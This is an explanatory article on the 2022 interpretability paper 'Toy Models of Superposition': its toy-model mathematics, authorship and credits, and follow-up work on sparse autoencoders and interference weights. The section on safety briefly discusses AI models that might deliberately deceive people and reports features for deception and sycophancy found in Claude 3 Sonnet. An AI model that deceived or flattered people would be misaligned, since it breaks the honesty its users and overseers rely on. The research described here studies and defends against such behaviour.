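# "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022): the paper, its authors and its influence

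## What did the paper set out to explain, and who did what?

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a research paper by Elhage, Hume and colleagues about how neural networks store information, came out on 14 September 2022. Fifteen of its sixteen authors were working with the AI company Anthropic, and one was at Harvard. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers study the numbers inside a trained network to try to work out what it computes. The team trained very small networks on artificial data and showed that such a network can store more separate properties of its input than it seems to have room for, though with some errors. They suspected that large networks do the same, and that this explains a puzzle about single neurons.

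### The puzzle

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one unit of a layer. It multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds the results, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The most common simple choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. People who want to interpret a network would like each neuron to represent one feature, a property of the input such as "is a curve" or "mentions a dog".

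Some neurons respond to a single feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier, InceptionV1, and found neurons that respond to curves at one particular angle. When they rotated the picture, one such neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. But the same classifier has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that the researchers optimised to excite it contain whiskers and furry legs, and also shiny car fronts, so it isn't responding to something subtle that cats and cars share. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, and a neuron with a single feature monosemantic. Monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations,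 English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

When neurons have several meanings, the weights between them are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can examine one at a time.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with m neurons has m dimensions. Instead of having its own neuron, a feature can have a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activation across the layer's neurons. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that fit grows exponentially with m if they can overlap slightly.

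A layer with two numbers shows the drawback of this. Every state of the layer is a point in a plane. Five arrows of length 1, evenly spaced around the centre, can represent five features, A to E in order. When A is active, the state moves out along arrow A. Each feature's reading is how far the state reaches along that feature's arrow. When A is fully active, A reads 1, but B and E, 72 degrees away on either side, read 0.31, and C and D read −0.81. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and it does the same to the small positive ones if the network first subtracts a little from every reading. So five features fit into two dimensions, provided only one is active at a time.

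When A and C are active together, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along B. The reading is 0.62 for B and 0.19 each for A and C, so B has the highest reading even though it is the only one of the three features that is absent.

Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely features are active. Rare features are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere with each other. Many features of language seem extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models have information about people who are only modestly well known, including several of the paper's authors. These people presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that such models process), so a neuron for each of them would be inactive nearly all the time. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network whose features share dimensions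 behaves roughly like a much larger network with a neuron for every feature, plus some noise.

Researchers see polysemanticity in individual neurons, but superposition is a claim about the whole layer, so polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. For example, if two features at right angles in a plane are turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions and the features do not interfere.

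Second, "feature" is loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and mostly use the third, that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. This works for curves, which have dedicated neurons in many vision networks. They concede that it helps much less with features that researchers have only hypothesised or seen in superposition, which are the common case. Researchers therefore have no agreed list of a real network's features to count and compare with its number of dimensions.

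### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than the paper. The earliest source its authors credit is Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. Their subject was word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language software represents words, which it computes from the company each word keeps in text. A word like "tie" has one embedding but several meanings: a garment, a drawn match, a physical act. Arora and colleagues argued that its embedding is approximately a weighted sum of the embeddings the separate meanings would have had:

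v(tie) ≈ α₁·v(tie, garment) + α₂·v(tie, match) + α₃·v(tie, act) + …

For a word with two senses, they proved, under a simplified model of how text arises, that each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that use that sense. To test this, they picked random pairs of words, replaced each pair with a single made-up word, and compared the new word's embedding with the predicted sum. For one standard type of embedding, the cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point the same way) was 0.91 with up to 1,000 pairs and fell to 0.77 with 30,000. To separate the senses of real words, they used sparse coding, searching for about 2,000 directions such that every word's embedding is a sum of just a few of them.

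Gabriel Goh applied this to deeper networks in a blog post, *Decoding The Thought Vector*. He split the list of numbers in the middle of an image-captioning network in the same way. For one photograph, he found two meaningful components, one for black-and-white pictures and one for people with umbrellas. Goh explained that a vector can hold far more components than it has entries, as long as few are present at once. He ended by asking why such structure should exist and how training produces it, which is roughly the question *Toy Models of Superposition* took up.

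The paper also grew out of earlier work on polysemantic neurons by Olah, who was then at OpenAI, and colleagues including Goh. They reported in an essay that one layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature no longer has its own neuron and is instead spread over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. They called this superposition and guessed that, because dogs and cars rarely appear in the same picture, the network can save a neuron this way and still tell the two apart later.

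The mathematics comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most entries are zero. For a list of n entries with at most k non-zero, the number of measurements needed is proportional to k·log(n/k). With a million entries and a hundred non-zero, that is around a thousand, times some constant. Compressed sensing may use any algorithm for the recovery, whereas a network layer is limited to one linear step and one nonlinear function.

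An earlier version of the paper traced feature superposition only to the work on polysemantic neurons. The authors added Arora and Goh to that history when they revised the web page.

Earlier researchers had studied trained networks, whose true features nobody knows, and found that superposition could explain what they saw. A sceptic could reply that the sparse components were just a convenient description. Elhage and colleagues instead made up the features themselves and fed them to the network, so they could check how many it stored and in which directions. They wrote that they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of feature superposition in a neural network. Because the features were made up, the result leaves open whether real data has features of this kind, and the team called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

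### The division of labour

The paper ends with an unusually detailed statement of who did what. Olah proposed the toy model, a network trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore the list. Elhage ran the first experiments with it.

Olah, with Elhage's help, ran the experiments that show when a feature has its own dimension, when it shares one and when the network drops it. Wattenberg contributed the theory behind those results, a version of the problem in which one can calculate the loss (the error score that training reduces) exactly for particular settings of the weights.

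The geometric results began when Elhage noticed that the average share of a dimension per feature was "sticky". It lingered at certain fractions as features became rarer, where one would expect it to shrink smoothly. Olah then defined feature dimensionality, which measures the share that each feature occupies, and Schiefer and Elhage investigated the shapes behind the fractions. The features formed the corners of regular figures, or polytopes, of which the five arrows above are a simple case. Wattenberg first looked at correlated features, which tend to occur together, and Olah went on to features that differ in importance or sparsity.

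Elhage, working with Schiefer and Olah, also found that the loss drops in sudden jumps during training, and Wattenberg found that the arrangement of features goes through a series of geometric changes as training proceeds. Elhage, again with help from Olah, used a network that computes absolute values to show that a network can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them. Olsson and Olah found evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a network to err.

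The statement attributes the theory to conversations among all the authors, but it credits a few steps to individuals. Kaplan rewrote the loss by grouping its terms by how many features are active at once, which separates the harmless cases from those with interference. Kaplan and Wattenberg independently saw that two features in one dimension was the simplest case worth solving. Schiefer and Drain clarified the connection to compressed sensing.

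Hume collected possible ways to undo superposition and pressed Olah on what the work means for AI safety. Elhage saw that being able to list every feature in a network might be important for safety, and Amodei developed this idea into an argument about ruling out harmful behaviour.

"Toy Models of Superposition" credits the remaining authors less specifically. It lists Henighan, Kravec, Lasenby, Grosse and McCandlish among those whose conversations especially shaped the theory, but credits none of them with a particular result. Lasenby and Grosse also did significant editing, as did Hatfield-Dodds and Chen, who have no other specific credit. Henighan later added a short comment with Olah, reporting that the geometric shapes are cleaner when more features compete for the space. Olah drafted most of the text and drew most of the figures, while Elhage, Hume, Wattenberg and Olsson wrote some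 of the sections.

Asterisks in the author list mark Elhage, Hume, Olsson, Schiefer and Wattenberg as core research contributors. Olah, the corresponding author, is listed last and has no asterisk, so the asterisks are a poor guide to how much he did.

Grosse's affiliation is also slightly puzzling. The paper lists only Anthropic and Harvard, and Harvard is Wattenberg's, but Grosse is a professor at Toronto. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which also carried Anthropic's name, lists him in a footnote under the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. According to an undated article in the University of Toronto's *What Now?* series, he joined Anthropic's technical staff during a sabbatical "last year". Most likely, Grosse took part in the 2022 work through Anthropic and the paper left out his university post.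 It is less certain whether he was formally on Anthropic's staff by that September.

Before publication, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the safety organisation Redwood Research reproduced many of the experiments from an early draft using their own code.

### The authors since 2022

Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah, four of the sixteen authors, co-founded Anthropic. All seven of the company's founders had left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo's company profile, last updated in May 2026. Amodei was still chief executive in June 2026, when *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported on the company's plans to go public.

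The details about the other three founders are less certain because they come from NeuronFeed, a profile site that doesn't date its pages. Its page *Sam McCandlish* says that McCandlish has been chief architect, focusing on training large models, since a reorganisation in October 2025. The page *Jared Kaplan* says that Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, a role that involves overseeing the safety assessments before each model release. The page *Chris Olah* credits Olah's team with finding millions of readable features inside Anthropic's model Claude.

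That work grew out of the 2023 follow-up by Bricken and colleagues, who set out to extract features from a small language model. Six of the 2022 paper's sixteen authors (Hume, Schiefer, Henighan, Kravec, Lasenby and Olah) also co-wrote the follow-up, but none of them was a core contributor. Adam Jermyn, who was a core contributor, had commented on the 2022 paper as an independent researcher and had written a sequel to it with Schiefer and Evan Hubinger on how to train toy models whose neurons are monosemantic.

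Another four, Grosse, Elhage, Kaplan and McCandlish, co-wrote an August 2023 paper on which training examples most affect a given behaviour of a language model. They studied the model through its training data instead of its neurons. Grosse was the first author, and Elhage was the core infrastructure contributor. As of August 2026, Grosse's University of Toronto page lists him as an associate professor of computer science and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he still works on tracing behaviour back to training data.

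Wattenberg remains at Harvard. His page at the university's Berkman Klein Center, which has entries up to February 2026, also lists a part-time position at Google DeepMind. The laboratory he co-leads has built a dashboard that displays what a chatbot's internal activations imply about its user, such as age or gender. He has also kept working on how to extract features from models, a problem the 2022 paper left open. ML Anthology's *Wattenberg, Martin* lists a 2025 paper, with nine co-authors, on making this extraction more stable in large vision models.

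## How does the toy model come to store more features than it has dimensions?

The toy model stores more features than it has dimensions when the extra features are rare enough that the interference they cause adds less to the loss than leaving them out would. This works only because the model ends in a ReLU.

### The set-up

Elhage and colleagues used synthetic inputs. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the basic experiments, the features are independent and equally sparse.

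The model first compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers:

h = Wx

W is a grid of learned weights with one column per feature. Column W_i is the arrow for feature i, like the five arrows in the plane described earlier, so h is the sum of the active features' arrows, each scaled by the feature's value. The second step turns h back into a list of n numbers:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives each feature's reading, and the bias b adds a learned constant to it. Before the ReLU, the reading for feature i is therefore

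‖W_i‖²·x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j)·x_j + b_i

The first term is the signal. The second is the interference, in which W_i·W_j measures how much two arrows overlap and is zero when they are at right angles.

The loss is the squared error, weighted by an importance I_i that the researchers set for each feature:

L = Σ_i I_i·(x_i − x′_i)²

Training adjusts W and b to lower the average of L over many inputs. Nothing in the loss rewards overlapping arrows as such.

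In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (S = 0.8), it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same model stores only as many features as it has dimensions, starting with the most important, however sparse the features are.

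### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case compresses two features into a single number h. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, the importances are 1 and I, and the bias is omitted.

One option is to store the first feature and ignore the second, with W = [1, 0]. The model then reconstructs the first feature perfectly but always outputs zero for the second, which is wrong whenever the second feature is active. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average loss is I·p/3.

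The other option is to store the two features as opposites, with W = [1, −1] and h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the second into zero, which is correct, so negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is active. If both are active, at 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Both are off by 0.5, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is (1 + I)·p²/6.

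Making the features rarer lowers the cost of ignoring in proportion to p, but the cost of sharing in proportion to p². Sharing is cheaper when p < 2I/(1 + I). For a minor second feature with I = 0.1, the crossing is at p ≈ 0.18:

| | Ignore the second feature | Store as opposites | Store as opposites, no ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | I·p/3 | (1 + I)·p²/6 | (1 + I)·p/3 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.183 |
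| p = 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.037 |

The last column shows why the linear model never stores two features in one dimension. Without a ReLU, the −0.8 in the example stays in the output, so a feature causes an error every time it is active, whether or not the other one is. The errors with and without sharing then both shrink in proportion to p, and sharing gives the larger error at every level of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues cite a general proof from earlier work that storing more features than dimensions is never optimal in linear networks.

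### An abrupt change, mostly

Where the two loss curves cross, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1, and the lowest achievable loss has a kink. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice melting. To test the calculation, they trained ten models at each point on a grid, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that each feature was active from 100% to 1%. The grid had three regions, much as the calculation predicts. The models ignored the second feature in one, stored both features in the single dimension in another, and stored only the second feature in the third.

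The position of the borders depends on details of the model. With a bias, a model that ignores the second feature can output that feature's average value, p/2, instead of zero. This lowers the loss from ignoring it to I·(p/3 − p²/4), which on its own would move the crossing for I = 0.1 from 0.18 to 0.16. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who reproduced the maps, found that they also look quite different with activation functions other than the ReLU.

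The hand calculation compares only a few settings of the weights. Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind who also reproduced these experiments, solved the two-feature case exactly for all weights, without the bias. In a comment published with the paper, he reported a regime that the authors had missed. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each. The model then stores the sum of the features and returns half of it for each, so its output does not distinguish between them. For two equally important features, this gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, against p²/3 for the opposite pair, so storing the sum gives the lower loss when the features are active more than 4/7 of the time.

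McGrath also found that in part of the map the best weights change smoothly from one arrangement to another, which explains a blurry patch where the three regions meet. So "phase change" describes some of the borders better than others. In some places the loss has two separate low points. McGrath suggested that if this is also true of larger models, it could explain the sudden drops in loss during training.

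Larger models behave broadly the same way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a rerun with one, two, four and eight features per dimension. With one feature per dimension, every feature kept its own dimension at all seven sparsity levels, so sparsity alone does not produce superposition. With two, 74% of the features shared dimensions at S = 0.3. With four or eight, the change to sharing came at higher sparsity, near S = 0.6. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance, distinguishes a partial stage, where the arrows overlap but some features are still missing, from a full stage, where the model represents every feature.

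### Pairs, pentagons and other shapes

To see how features share space, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Ŵ_i is the arrow W_i rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents the feature, and the denominator adds up the squared overlap of every feature's arrow, including its own, with Ŵ_i. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1. In an opposite pair of arrows of length 1, the denominator is 1 + 1, so D = 1/2. In a pentagon, with the overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81 from the earlier example, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so D = 2/5, as expected when five features share two dimensions equally.

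The team then trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The values of D clustered at 3/4 (a tetrahedron, with four features in three dimensions), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (an opposite pair), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a square antiprism, a twisted box with eight corners in three dimensions). Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots with little trouble.

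The shapes resemble the solutions to the Thomson problem, which concerns how electrical charges spread out on a sphere. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a special case that shows why. If exactly one feature is active, all features are equally important, the arrows have length 1 and there is no bias, then training minimises the sum of ReLU(W_i·W_j)² over all pairs. A pair of arrows adds to this sum only if they point towards each other, so minimising it spreads the arrows out.

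In a 30-dimensional space, the features form small shapes of one, two or three dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that these shapes sit at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape. That makes it less likely that several interfering features are active at once, which the ReLU handles badly.

The neat fractions are probably the least general result in the paper. Its authors thought they might be partly a quirk of the model, and later work supports this. According to the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues studied the same measure under the name "capacity" in a model with a quadratic output instead of a ReLU, where the features tend to form one large block. The 2026 rerun also produced a case that fits none of the named shapes. With 160 features in 20 dimensions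 at 99% sparsity, every feature had a D of about 0.08, so low that the standard cutoff would classify them all as dropped. But the loss was low, so the model was evidently storing them, each overlapping a little with many others.

Scherlis and colleagues found a more general reason why rare features share dimensions. In their model, features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is high when most of a feature's variation comes from occasional large values, as it does for a feature that is nearly always zero.

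Real features are not independent, and correlations between them affect how the toy model arranges them. When features tend to be active together, as fur, ears and eyes might be in pictures of animals, the model usually puts them at right angles, because any overlap would often cause errors. If there isn't room for that, it puts them side by side. With even less room, it merges them and stores only their shared component. Features that are rarely active together tend to end up opposite each other. In an experiment with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, very sparse features formed a hexagon, with the two features in each pair next to each other. As the features became active more often, each pair gradually collapsed into a single direction.

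### How many features can a layer hold?

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with its width, m, but the network also has to recover a feature while others are active. The number of features it can store therefore depends on how it recovers them.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a width of about k²·log n is enough for a single linear step to read every feature to within a small error, for every combination of up to k active features out of n. They also proved that a width nearly quadratic in k is necessary. The k² arises because the interference from k active features can add up in the same direction. Each overlap must therefore be smaller than about 1/k, and keeping overlaps that small takes about k²·log n dimensions. Compressed sensing needs only the k·log(n/k) given earlier, because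 its algorithms search for a sparse list that fits h instead of reading each feature separately.

Garg and colleagues also showed that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the readout barely helps if the guarantee must cover the worst case. The ReLU can still be essential in the toy model because that model is trained on average error. When both features in an opposite pair are fully active, h is zero, exactly as when neither is active, so the pair fails in the worst case. This failure adds little to the average error if it rarely happens.

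The same gap appears in the toy model's own formula. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied ReLU(WᵀWx + b) for features that are either 0 or 1, and asked when the output correctly shows which features are active. In their example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, any two arrows overlap by 1/7 or −1/7. If three features are active, then before the bias is added, an inactive feature has a value of at most 3/7 and an active one at least 5/7, so a suitable negative bias always separates them. With four active, both can have a value of 4/7, so no bias is guaranteed to work. Yet in the case they plot, six features are active and a bias of −6/7 still identifies exactly those six.

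With random inputs, positive and negative interference mostly cancel. For well-spread arrows, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that the formula almost always identifies the active features when their number is well below m/log n. In the worst case, the limit is only about √m. For a purely linear readout, Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, found the matching width, about k·log n, when the set of active features is fixed in advance and the arrows are random. The width therefore has to grow quadratically with k only if the readout must work for every combination of active features, and a network trained on average error doesn't need that guarantee.

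Even so, the toy model cannot store exponentially many features at a fixed level of sparsity. If each of n features is active with probability p, about p·n are active at once, and that number grows as features are added. Elhage and colleagues used compressed sensing to show that the number of dimensions, m, must then be at least proportional to n·p·log(1/p). At a given p, doubling the number of features takes roughly twice as many dimensions, though rarer features need fewer dimensions each.

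### Computing with shared neurons

So far the model has only stored numbers and returned them. Its middle layer applies no nonlinear function, so it has no neurons in the strict sense, and rotating all the arrows together changes no output. To study polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues needed a task that requires a nonlinear middle layer.

The team trained the network to compute the absolute value of each input, with inputs now ranging from −1 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can do this exactly for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. The team gave 40 neurons 100 features of steadily decreasing importance. Each neuron served one feature when the features were frequently active, but when they were sparse, many neurons served several, and the network approximated the absolute value of more features than it had neurons. The neurons for the most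 important features tended to stay monosemantic.

In a smaller network of this type, the team traced how two features share a neuron. One neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and passes its output to A's result with weight ½ and to B's with weight 2. When B is −1, the neuron contributes the correct 1 to B's result and only ¼ to A's. When A is 1, it contributes the correct 1 to A's result but an incorrect 4 to B's. Nearly all the interference therefore falls on B's result, where the network can cancel it: a second neuron pushes that result below zero, and the final ReLU removes the error.

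Computing new features takes more width than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, considered networks that must output N features, each of which is true when two particular input features are both active. Storing N features takes only about log N dimensions if few are active at once, but computing them takes at least about √(N·log N) neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would take tens of dimensions to store and thousands of neurons to compute.

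The proof counts the possible lists of N pairs. There are so many that specifying one takes about N·log N bits, which the network's weights must hold. A layer with m neurons has about m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least about N·log N. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit, with about √N·log N neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that the limit applies to a network design that must be able to handle any list of pairs. A particular function can need far fewer neurons. For example, Hänni and colleagues constructed a layer that computes all pairwise combinations of n stored features with only about √n neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

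These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over whether it does. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. They took this as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the design had accidentally mixed the features into the target. When they removed the mixing, the trained network lost its advantage.

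Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixing. When they trained the network on squared error, it again handled half the features and dropped the others, even though squared error had been enough to produce sharing in the absolute-value experiment. They then raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones. The network then handled all 100 features about equally well, though imperfectly. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

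## How did the paper change interpretability research?

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition largely because it is an obstacle to showing that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Testing cannot show this, because nobody can try every input. But if researchers could list every feature in a model, they could make claims about all of them at once. They probably couldn't claim that a model has no feature for deception, since a model that represents the world has to represent deception too. They might still be able to show that the deception features play no part in particular circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. Researchers later called this plan enumerative safety. Superposition blocks it because most features have no neuron of their own, so researchers cannot list the features by going through the neurons.

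"Toy Models of Superposition" proposed three ways to deal with superposition. The first was to train models without it, for example by penalising neuron activity. This worked in toy models, but a model without superposition needs a neuron for every feature, so it would perform worse than an ordinary model of the same size. The second was to train a model as usual and then search its activations for the directions that represent features. This doesn't reduce the model's performance, but nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for, and in a large model the search becomes a huge engineering problem. The third was to combine the two by training a model with somewhat less superposition, which would make the search easier but still reduce performance somewhat.

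### Training without superposition

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger tried the first option later in 2022, in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They found that a small network can reach the same loss with more or fewer monosemantic neurons, depending on which solution it learns, and that moderately negative biases make monosemantic neurons more likely. Adding neurons also helped, but required more computation.

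Polysemantic neurons were harder to eliminate in language models. Bricken and colleagues even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and has to predict the next token. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each has its own correct next token. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict the token with certainty when A occurs but otherwise has to guess among three, so the average loss is ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The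 polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though the features never overlap. Squared error doesn't necessarily favor polysemantic neurons in this way, but language models train on cross-entropy, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that the approach could not produce fully monosemantic language models.

### Searching for the features afterwards

Most of the field took the second option, and its main tool became the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is meant to reverse the toy model's compression. It takes only h, the activations of some layer, and estimates which features produced them.

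It does this in two steps. First it computes an activation for each of a large number of candidate features:

f_i(h) = ReLU(e_i·h + b_i)

Then it tries to rebuild the layer's activations by adding up one direction d_i per active feature, plus a constant c:

ĥ = c + Σ_i f_i(h)·d_i

Training adjusts e, b, d and c to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ_i f_i(h)·‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, there would be endless ways to write h as a sum, because there are more directions than dimensions. The penalty favours sums with few active features. It includes the length of d_i so that the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

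An autoencoder can give the wrong answer even if it has learned all five arrows in the plane correctly. When A and C are both fully active, their arrows add up to 0.62 of arrow B. The autoencoder could rebuild this point as A plus C, for a penalty of 2λ, or as B alone, for 0.62λ. The loss is lower for B, even though A and C are the active features. Like the toy model, the method relies on such coincidences being rare.

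In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested the idea on made-up data, with 512 known features squeezed into 256 dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder recovered the features. Bricken and colleagues then applied it to a real but very small transformer (the standard design for language models), with one layer and 512 neurons. They had also tried more powerful search algorithms, but worried, among other things, that these might find features the model itself could not access, whereas an autoencoder is built much like a layer of the model.

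Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations, and studied one with 4,096 features closely. Its features were mostly easier to interpret than the neurons, and included one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. Similar features turned up in different models, which suggests that they aren't an accident of one training run. But a feature in a small autoencoder often split into several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. The number of features therefore depends partly on how many the autoencoder is built to have, which is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list. The researchers also looked for a single metric to judge whether an autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them.

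*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a model in public use, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The team trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as text, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to errors in code, sycophancy and deception. When the team artificially strengthened or weakened features, the model's behaviour changed in ways that matched their interpretations of those features. They cautioned that a feature for lying is only weak evidence that the model lies, since a model can represent lying without doing it.

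Templeton and colleagues had shown that the method scales, but they were far from finding every feature. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces a model's activations at one layer, the model usually predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. If the missing part contains features that matter, a claim about "all features" would not hold.

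### Circuits and interference weights

A list of features would also need an account of how the features affect each other. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attempted this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding its activations, so it can replace the layer's neurons. With 30 million features across all the layers, they could trace which features led to a given answer. For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

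These diagrams describe one prompt at a time. Reading the weights between features directly would be more useful, since they apply to every prompt, but many of those weights appear to be meaningless. Olah, Turner and Conerly isolated the problem in July 2025 by returning to the 2022 toy model. Its formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), contains a grid of weights, WᵀW, that connects every input feature to every output feature. For the five arrows, the grid has 25 entries. The five useful ones equal 1 and pass each feature to its own output. The other twenty are 0.31 or −0.81 and are called interference weights. The −0.81 between features A and C exists only because they share a plane, but someone who saw only the grid might conclude that A suppresses C. In the toy model, a weight's effect on the loss was a good guide to whether it was useful or interference.

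In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code, with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million weights. Training cannot set each weight separately because they all pass through a bottleneck of 256 numbers.

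The team scored each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over real text. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. So whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because other connections outweigh this one, whose effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". None of the three paths through the model ranks "E" first. Their top-ranked tokens are "Mrs", "ely" and "ATION", and "E" wins because all three paths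 score it fairly highly.

This is good evidence that interference weights exist in a trained language model. Tokens are units that anyone can read, so the example doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features. The example also shows that the size of a weight can be misleading, although for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were the useful ones.

Removing the interference solved only part of the problem, because even a one-layer model still had millions of useful weights to read. Turner and colleagues could delete the least effective 70% of the weights and raise the loss by only 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. But keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, damaged the model badly. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average. The team estimated that preserving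 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights (about 8 million), and preserving 99% would take 13.6% (about 45 million).

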